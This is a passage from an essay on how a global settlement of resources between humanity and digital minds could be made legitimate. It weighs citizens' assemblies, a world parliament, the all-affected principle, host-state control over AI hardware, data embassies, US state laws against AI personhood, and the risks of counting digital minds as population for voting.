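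Members of a citizens' assembly resemble the public at the start, but deliberation is supposed to change their minds, so they may resemble it much less by the end. Their initial resemblance is therefore a weak reason to defer to them. If you still disagree with the result, you can't tell whether you would have changed your mind too or stayed in the minority. You also defer to elected politicians, but you can choose one who shares your views and vote against that person next time.

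Both global assemblies provide some evidence for this objection. According to Wilson, support for protecting forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the 2026 deliberations. Better information might explain the whole increase. But in the 2021 assembly, Curato and colleagues found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed, even though about a third of the members had arrived unconvinced that climate change was a global crisis. They also found no deep criticism of capitalism, possibly because an expert committee had chosen how to frame the evidence. Someone with either view could reasonably doubt that the assembly had considered it.

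People already defer to strangers on juries, but a jury only applies existing laws to a single case. A settlement would be closer to writing a constitution.

A better reply is to put the assembly's proposal to a popular vote. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia proposed a new voting system. In the referendum the next year, almost 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% it needed. The assembly's members had studied the question for most of a year, but other citizens could still reject its proposal, so Lafont's objection has little force against this arrangement. But a worldwide version would need free referendums in countries that don't have free elections.

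An assembly could also have the power to send a draft settlement back to governments with questions they must answer in public. This requires much less deference, because the assembly would only demand reasons. Lafont herself thinks such bodies can usefully challenge decisions and start public debates. Sending a draft back would delay the settlement, so this power would still need a time limit.

### A parliament that starts small

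An elected parliament would let people remove their representatives. Democracy Without Borders supports "We The Peoples", a campaign backed by 189 organisations that calls for a UN Parliamentary Assembly. The General Assembly could create one as an advisory body under Article 22 of the UN Charter, which lets it set up subsidiary organs. This would not require amending the Charter, so the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto it. National parliaments could send some of their members at first, and direct elections could come later.

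The European Parliament began in 1952 with delegates from national parliaments, held its first direct elections in 1979, and gradually gained power over laws and the budget. Voters didn't become more interested as it grew stronger. Turnout was 62% in 1979 and about 51% in 2024. A world parliament would be further from most people's lives, so they would probably know even less about its work.

The international lawyers Richard Falk and Andrew Strauss proposed a faster route in *Foreign Affairs* in 2001. In their plan, 20 to 30 economically and geographically diverse states would sign a treaty to create an elected parliament, and others could join when they were ready. Falk and Strauss expected the parliament to gain influence because its members could claim to speak for voters, and citizens elsewhere would press their governments to let them vote too. The International Criminal Court also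 began without the great powers, in 2002. It now has about 120 members, but the United States, China, Russia and India still haven't joined.

Starting small makes a world parliament easier to create but weakens its claim to represent humanity. Only states that allowed free elections could properly take part, and by V-Dem's count only about a quarter of humanity lives in democracies. If the parliament included everyone, most of its seats would go to countries where people can't freely choose their representatives.

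Sharing out the seats is difficult too. If seats were strictly proportional to population and Tuvalu had one, the parliament would need about 820,000 members. In a parliament of 800, each seat would represent about 10 million people, so India would have 142 seats, China 138 and the United States 34. The 97 least populous UN members would together have about 30. Guaranteeing each of them a seat would raise their total to 97, leaving fewer for larger countries. The European Parliament makes a similar compromise. Malta has six seats and Germany has 96, so each German member represents roughly nine times as many people as each Maltese member. Proposals for a world parliament often do the same, giving larger countries more seats but fewer per person.

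Members of a world parliament wouldn't have to vote by country, however. They could form parties across borders, as members of the European Parliament do, and an Indian trade unionist might vote with a Brazilian one against the wishes of both their governments. This could help domestic minorities, whose views may go unrepresented when a foreign ministry speaks for the whole country.

The most serious weakness of Falk and Strauss's parliament is that it would have little power to carry out its decisions. MacDonald argues in *Sovereignty, democracy, and global political legitimacy* that theorists of democracy concentrate on how people make collective choices and neglect whether an institution can act on them. This omission matters little when they study states, which already have officials, courts and police. MacDonald holds that a global institution's legitimacy depends partly on its ability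 to govern. A world parliament could vote for a fair division of solar energy, but states and companies would still control the solar collectors.

### What people tell pollsters

The public seems more open to these ideas than most governments. In a 2005 poll for the BBC, about 63% of respondents across 18 countries supported a directly elected UN parliament with powers equal to the General Assembly's.

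In a later study, published in 2022, Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States about which features they wanted in the UN. They asked respondents to choose between pairs of imaginary versions of the UN, with rules that varied at random, so that they could measure how much each rule affected people's choices. Respondents tended to prefer versions that gave the UN more authority over states, and versions that gave elected representatives a role alongside governments.

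In a 2024 study, Ghassim and Markus Pauli asked people in 17 countries about a world government. Some respondents read about a world government in general, while others read about one that would be democratic, deal only with global problems, or both. Support was broad when the government had both features. The main exception was the United States.

Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch tested whether people would also accept a cost. They described a worldwide carbon price that would fund a small basic income for every adult on Earth, and told respondents what it would cost a typical person in their country ($85 a month in the United States). About three-quarters of Europeans and just over half of Americans supported it.

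Respondents were answering hypothetical questions, and no party had campaigned against the proposals. The questions also concerned sharing with other humans, and people who would give up $85 a month for poor families may feel very differently about giving it up for digital minds. As with any poll, the results bear only on legitimacy in the sociological sense.

### Everyone who is affected

The philosopher Robert Goodin gave an influential argument for a worldwide electorate in 2007. Every democracy needs a list of voters, but people can't choose the first list by voting, because someone would have to decide who could take part in that vote. Goodin thinks territory and nationality are only rough substitutes for what matters, which is that people's interests affect one another. The better rule, which philosophers call the all-affected principle, is that everyone whose interests a decision affects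 should have a say in it.

Working out who counts as affected is surprisingly hard. Suppose Britain votes on whether to give 5% of its income to its former colonies in Africa. If only people affected by the actual decision may vote, we need to know the result before we can choose the voters. A "no" would also seem to leave Africans unaffected, although they would miss out on a large sum of money. Goodin concludes that the principle has to include everyone who might be affected by any possible decision. Since an electorate could in theory decide almost anything, almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything.

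Many readers take this as a reason to reject the principle, because it seems absurd to give people in Peru a vote on parking in Oslo. Goodin accepts that a worldwide electorate may not be practical and suggests alternatives, such as limiting what each country can do to outsiders or making it compensate them. A settlement would affect everyone, so this objection doesn't apply to it. You could therefore reject Goodin's general conclusion and still think all humans should have a say in this case.

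Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, doesn't think affected interests are enough to justify a world democracy. Kant held that people who can't avoid interacting must live under common laws to treat one another justly. Lefkowitz argues that people who can treat one another justly by limiting their interactions may choose whether to have common laws. Lefkowitz thinks states can mostly do this at present by respecting a few basic rules, such as those against aggression and cross-border pollution. Forcing everyone into a world democracy would therefore needlessly turn some peoples into permanent minorities.

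This argument is strong against a general world government but weaker against a body that only divides resources with digital minds. Countries could perhaps decide for themselves while each ran a modest number of digital minds on its own energy. They could no longer do so if digital populations grew quickly and competed for sunlight in space, because any sunlight one country's digital minds used would be unavailable to everyone else. Lefkowitz accepts that climate policy may be one of the very few matters in which everyone on Earth has a significant and roughly equal stake. A settlement with digital minds would probably be another.

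Even then, common rules wouldn't have to come from a world parliament. Lefkowitz separates the duty to have such rules from the question of how to make them, and thinks an unelected body can have some authority. Lefkowitz draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if people do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. National politicians know little about foreigners and have strong incentives to favour their own citizens, so an international body wouldn't have to be very good to treat people more justly than they do. On this view, a body that met Buchanan and Keohane's Complex Standard could have a claim to obedience without elections.

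Raz's second condition, that getting the right answer must matter more than deciding for oneself, is harder for a settlement to meet. Safety standards plausibly meet it. But many people would think that humans should decide for themselves how much humanity gives up, and to whom, even if experts would decide it better.

### A humans-only electorate

Taken literally, the all-affected principle would also give votes to digital minds, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use it to support a vote by all humans. Goodin's argument depends on interests, and digital minds may have interests too. A decision about humanity's share would affect them at least as much as us, since it could determine whether they had enough energy to keep running.

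Even this might not be enough on Goodin's version. A settlement could determine which digital minds come to exist, so the possibly affected would include minds that don't exist yet. These future minds can't vote, and there is no obvious way to count them.

Another common rule is that everyone subject to a law should have a say in making it. This rule would also give digital minds a vote, because they would be subject to the settlement, and governments might control their lives far more completely than ours. The vote could be limited to beings who can understand and discuss the decision, but many digital minds would presumably pass that test more easily than the average voter.

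I think a humans-only vote is easier to defend if it binds only humans. When a trade union negotiates with an employer, only its members vote on whether to accept an offer, although the result also affects the employer's shareholders. The members' vote binds the union but not the employer. Humans could likewise vote on what their representatives may offer or accept, with every human having an equal claim to take part. But they couldn't use the all-affected principle to justify imposing the result on digital minds that had no say in it.

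## Data embassies and AI personhood laws: the power of the host state

A worldwide vote could settle what humans were willing to offer digital minds, but the minds would still run on hardware, nearly all of which is inside some country's borders. That country, the host state, would have the first say over what happened to the minds.

### What a host state controls

In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice held that a state may not use its power on another state's territory without permission. Other governments can protest about how a host state treats digital minds, or restrict trade with it, but they can't send in inspectors or shut off the electricity unless the host agrees.

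The host state's legislature can decide whether a digital mind is a person, a product or something in between. Its tax office can tax the mind's earnings, its courts can seize the servers from an owner in debt, and its regulators can order the operator to shut the mind down. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar that has not become law, would create a US federal agency to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". If one of those systems were a digital mind, its host would be ordering its death, and no other state would have a clear legal right to intervene.

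Humans have some protection against the state they live in, because human rights treaties limit what it may do to them and foreigners can ask their own government for help. No treaty gives digital minds similar rights, and a digital mind would have no nationality unless a state chose to grant it one. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen, which Chesterman dismisses as a publicity stunt.

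A host state's control is incomplete because software is easier to move than servers. An owner who disliked a new tax could copy a digital mind to another country, if that country had suitable spare hardware.

### Where the hardware is

Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries, about a sixth of the world's states, had specialised AI data centres. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure.

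*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, which have nearly four-fifths of the world's people. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because of American export controls. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts only three Chinese sites among the 60 largest that companies are running or building.

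These figures are less precise than they look. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought top-end chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. A body that assigned votes or duties based on where hardware is located would have to rely on estimates like these.

The location of hardware also doesn't determine who owns or uses it. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, some of it abroad, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that customers can use many of the machines remotely. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish where companies are headquartered from where they operate. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those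 activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov caution that hosting a company's headquarters or operations doesn't by itself give a government control.

A digital mind might belong to a company in California, work for a client in Kenya and run on a server in Malaysia. The US government could put pressure on the company, and a 2018 law already lets US authorities demand data that American companies store abroad, but only Malaysian police could lawfully enter the building that houses the server.

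### American states that have already decided

In a federal country, a local legislature may act before the national government does. Four American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in April 2026. UNESCO's provision on legal personality takes the same position, but these laws are binding. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a Democratic legislator plans another in Kentucky.

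Tennessee's law may matter most, because the state hosts Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. The law, summarised in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), excludes AI, software, computer hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code. It passed by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House.

Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids every governmental entity in the state, including the courts, from granting or recognising AI personhood. So even if another country made an AI system a legal person, a Utah judge apparently couldn't recognise that status. The same section covers plants, weather and astronomical objects. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) explains that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list, and that Washington's sponsor was reacting to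 a city that had given legal rights to a river. In most of these states, legislators seem to have settled the status of digital minds while arguing about something else. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, challenged Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), and the case was still pending in June 2026.

Ohio's more thorough bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state", and its definition of AI expressly covers superintelligence. It would bar AI systems from owning property, marrying or serving as company directors. The ban on AI directors would close a gap in the enacted laws, which according to AI Frontiers don't address whether an AI system could run a company. The bill has not passed, and in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations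 before year ends*, Trau (2026) expected no AI rules from the legislature before its December deadline.

The Ohio bill's clause on assets matters most for a settlement. Anything an AI system generates or manages would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Suppose a global body reserved a share of resources for humans and assigned the rest to digital minds. In a state with this rule, the digital minds' share would legally belong to the companies that ran them, which would make a few humans extraordinarily rich.

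A law that only banned AI personhood would do less damage. American law already lets people leave money in trust for a pet, although the pet can't own anything, and a trustee could hold resources for digital minds in the same way.

The legislators have some good reasons. Like UNESCO's members, they want people and companies to stay responsible for what AI does. AI Frontiers suggests banning only the dangerous rights, such as voting, and leaving the rest open. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. It goes too far in claiming that the laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal its own law by an ordinary vote. But somebody has to start the repeal, and digital minds couldn't reward them with votes.

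About 13.5 million people live in the four states with such laws, less than 0.2% of humanity. Congress could override the states, and so could a treaty, though perhaps not until Congress passed a law to carry it out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the authorities had not told of their right to consular help. President Bush asked the states to comply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that the ruling did not bind Texas without a law from Congress, and Texas executed one of the men that August. A global body could face the same obstacle in Tennessee even after the United States had ratified a settlement.

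### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

A host can also promise not to use its powers. In June 2017 Luxembourg agreed to house copies of Estonia's government data, so that Estonia could keep its public services running if it lost its servers at home. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, called the site "our territory, our jurisdiction" (Euronews, 2019).

The treaty is less generous than that. Luxembourg's government explained it to parliament in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), which adds that the centre is not legally an embassy and that no individual receives immunity. The main terms are:

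- Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's approval, which the treaty presumes in a fire or similar emergency.
- Nobody may search or seize the premises, and Estonia's equipment is immune from all legal process.
- The stored data count as Estonian state archives, and Estonia may encrypt its communications.
- Estonia may not use the premises in ways that conflict with the agreement's purpose or with international law.
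- International and EU law govern the agreement, Luxembourg's law fills the gaps, and three arbitrators decide disputes that the two governments can't resolve.
- Either country can end the agreement on 24 months' notice.

According to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia wanted a special treaty because it didn't want to be the first to test in court whether ordinary diplomatic law protects servers. Monaco later made a similar arrangement, which Luxembourg's parliament approved in November 2022 (DLA Piper, *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg*, 2022).

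If Estonia ran digital minds in its data centre in Luxembourg, the treaty would protect them from Luxembourg but not from Estonia. It treats the equipment as Estonia's assets and everything stored on it as Estonia's archives, so Estonia could delete a mind as freely as any other file.

The ban on entry might even make the minds worse off. Secrecy is good for state archives, but it would prevent anyone outside Estonia's government from checking how many minds were running or whether they were suffering. Prisons are a better comparison than embassies. A UN subcommittee can visit places of detention in every state that has joined a 2002 protocol to the UN Convention against Torture.

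The exit clause also suits records better than minds. Two years is plenty of time to move a backup, which loses nothing if it is off for a month. A population of digital minds would have to find another country with enough hardware and a willing government in that time.

Two states could write a better treaty for digital minds, one that would forbid either government to delete them, admit independent inspectors, and oblige the host to keep the servers running until another host was ready. They could do this now without a mandate from anyone else, since they would be limiting only their own powers. But the treaty would protect the minds only if the host complied. In April 2024, for example, Ecuador's police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president, although diplomatic law plainly forbids such entry.

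### Hardware in orbit

In November 2025, the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an advanced Nvidia chip. Servers in space are outside every state's territory but still subject to national law, because under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Digital minds on a satellite would live under the law of its state of registry, much as a ship's crew lives under the law of the flag state.

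Shipping is a discouraging precedent. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant tonnage, mostly for foreign owners who want low taxes and light regulation. A company that wanted to create digital minds without limits on their number or rules about their welfare would have a similar reason to look for a lax space registry.

Space law makes this somewhat harder. Only a launching state, meaning one that launches a satellite, arranges its launch, or provides the territory or facility, can register it. Launching states are also liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground. But a small country could qualify by arranging the launch, and its liability would not cover cruelty to digital minds on board. Tonga built a similar business. In the late 1980s it claimed 16 orbital positions for communications satellites, far more than it could use, and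 later leased some to foreign companies.

A state with a lax registry would have little practical control over the satellites it registered. Tonga's police couldn't board one, so the government would have to tell the operator to send a command, perhaps from a ground station in another country. Nor could officials inspect a satellite in port, as they can a badly run ship. The parties to a settlement would do better to deny launches, ground stations and customers to satellites that broke the settlement's limits, whichever state had registered them.

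### If digital residents counted as population

A host would gain even more if its digital residents gave it more votes. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) expects between millions and tens of billions of digital minds in the decades to 2050, most of them running on servers. Shiller counts AI systems with observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, whether or not they are conscious, so these are candidates for moral concern rather than confirmed digital minds.

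Suppose states vote in proportion to population, and one state has *h* billion people and *d* billion digital minds. Nobody else hosts any, the world has *H* billion humans, and each digital mind counts as a fraction *w* of a person. The host's share of the vote is:

(h + wd) / (H + wd)

If votes are weighted by population, a state with 350 million of the world's 8.2 billion humans has 4.3% of the vote. If it also hosts 10 billion digital minds and each counts as much as a human, it has 10.35 billion of 18.2 billion votes, or about 57%, and can win any simple-majority vote alone.

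It may be more realistic to spread the 10 billion minds across countries in proportion to recent AI computing power. The United States, with 72% of them, would then have about 41% of the vote. If India hosted none, its share would fall from 18% to 8% with no change in its population.

The United States once used a rule like this among its own states. The Constitution of 1787 gave each state seats in the House of Representatives according to its free population plus three-fifths of the people enslaved there, who had no vote. In 1793 this gave the Southern slave states 47 seats, instead of the roughly 33 they would have had if only free people had counted. Counting enslaved people in full would have given their enslavers even more power, which is why Southern delegates had asked for it, though many people now object to the fraction because it treated a human being as three-fifths of a person.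 Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania complained at the convention that a Georgian who went to Africa and enslaved people there would gain votes. Under a similar rule for digital minds, the owner of a data centre could gain votes much faster.

Chesterman warns that comparing AI with oppressed humans can trivialise the achievement of human rights. The comparison here is about giving someone extra votes for those under their control, so it doesn't depend on AI and oppressed humans suffering alike.

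Counting each system as a fraction of a person wouldn't solve the problem for a settlement either. At three-fifths, the host in the example would still have 45% of the vote. Shiller has a more careful way to weigh a system, although it isn't meant for elections. It scores five traits from 1 to 3, squares the total and divides by 225, so a system with 9 points out of 15 gets a weight of 0.36. Ten billion such systems would give the host 33.5% of the vote, just enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

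Counting them would be difficult too. As Shiller points out, one model on one group of chips might serve as a hundred different people's virtual friend, so a census could record one mind or a hundred. The host would run the census and benefit from the higher number.

American history suggests that giving digital minds their own vote would not remove the objection. After the Civil War, the Fourteenth Amendment counted Black Americans in full when dividing House seats among the states. Southern states then stopped most Black citizens from voting but kept the seats gained by counting them. The amendment provided for such states to lose seats, but Congress never enforced this. A host could control digital voters far more thoroughly, since it could have the operator edit, copy or delete them.

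### Limiting the host's advantage

A body that represents only the human side should count only humans. This simple rule removes the incentive to copy digital minds, but it changes only the vote. The host with 4.3% could still let its digital population double during the talks, threaten to shut it down, or refuse to carry out the result. It might even influence the digital minds' side of the bargain, because minds that an operator can delete cannot negotiate freely. Even a body with a perfect mandate from humans could therefore end up making a deal with the host's government instead of with the digital minds.

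States could go further and bar hosts from votes in which they have a special interest. A broad ban would be unfair and probably unworkable. Excluding just the United States and China would deny representation to hundreds of millions of people who own no part of a data centre, and neither government would join on those terms. A lower threshold for exclusion would shut out dozens of countries. The ban would also miss states whose companies kept their servers abroad. It is easier to defend a narrower rule, under which a host could vote on humanity's share but not on whether it had broken the settlement or whether inspectors should enter its data centres.

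International custody would directly address the host's physical power. A small working example is the reserve of low-enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019. The agency owns the uranium and can sell it to member states that lose their normal supply, while Kazakhstan provides the site and guards it. An international body could own servers in the same way, with the same protection against seizure as a data embassy and its own inspectors on site.

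Unlike uranium, which can sit in a cylinder for decades, digital minds would need constant electricity, and the host would still supply it. Keeping copies of each mind on servers in more than one country would make it harder for any single government to shut the minds down. It is unclear whether a copy restarted elsewhere would be the same individual or a replacement.

The larger difficulty is getting the hosts to agree. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was running. A country with most of the world's AI hardware would have to give up far more than a store of uranium. The custodian would also take over the power to switch off every mind in its care, so states would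 need a way to remove its managers without relying on the largest hosts.
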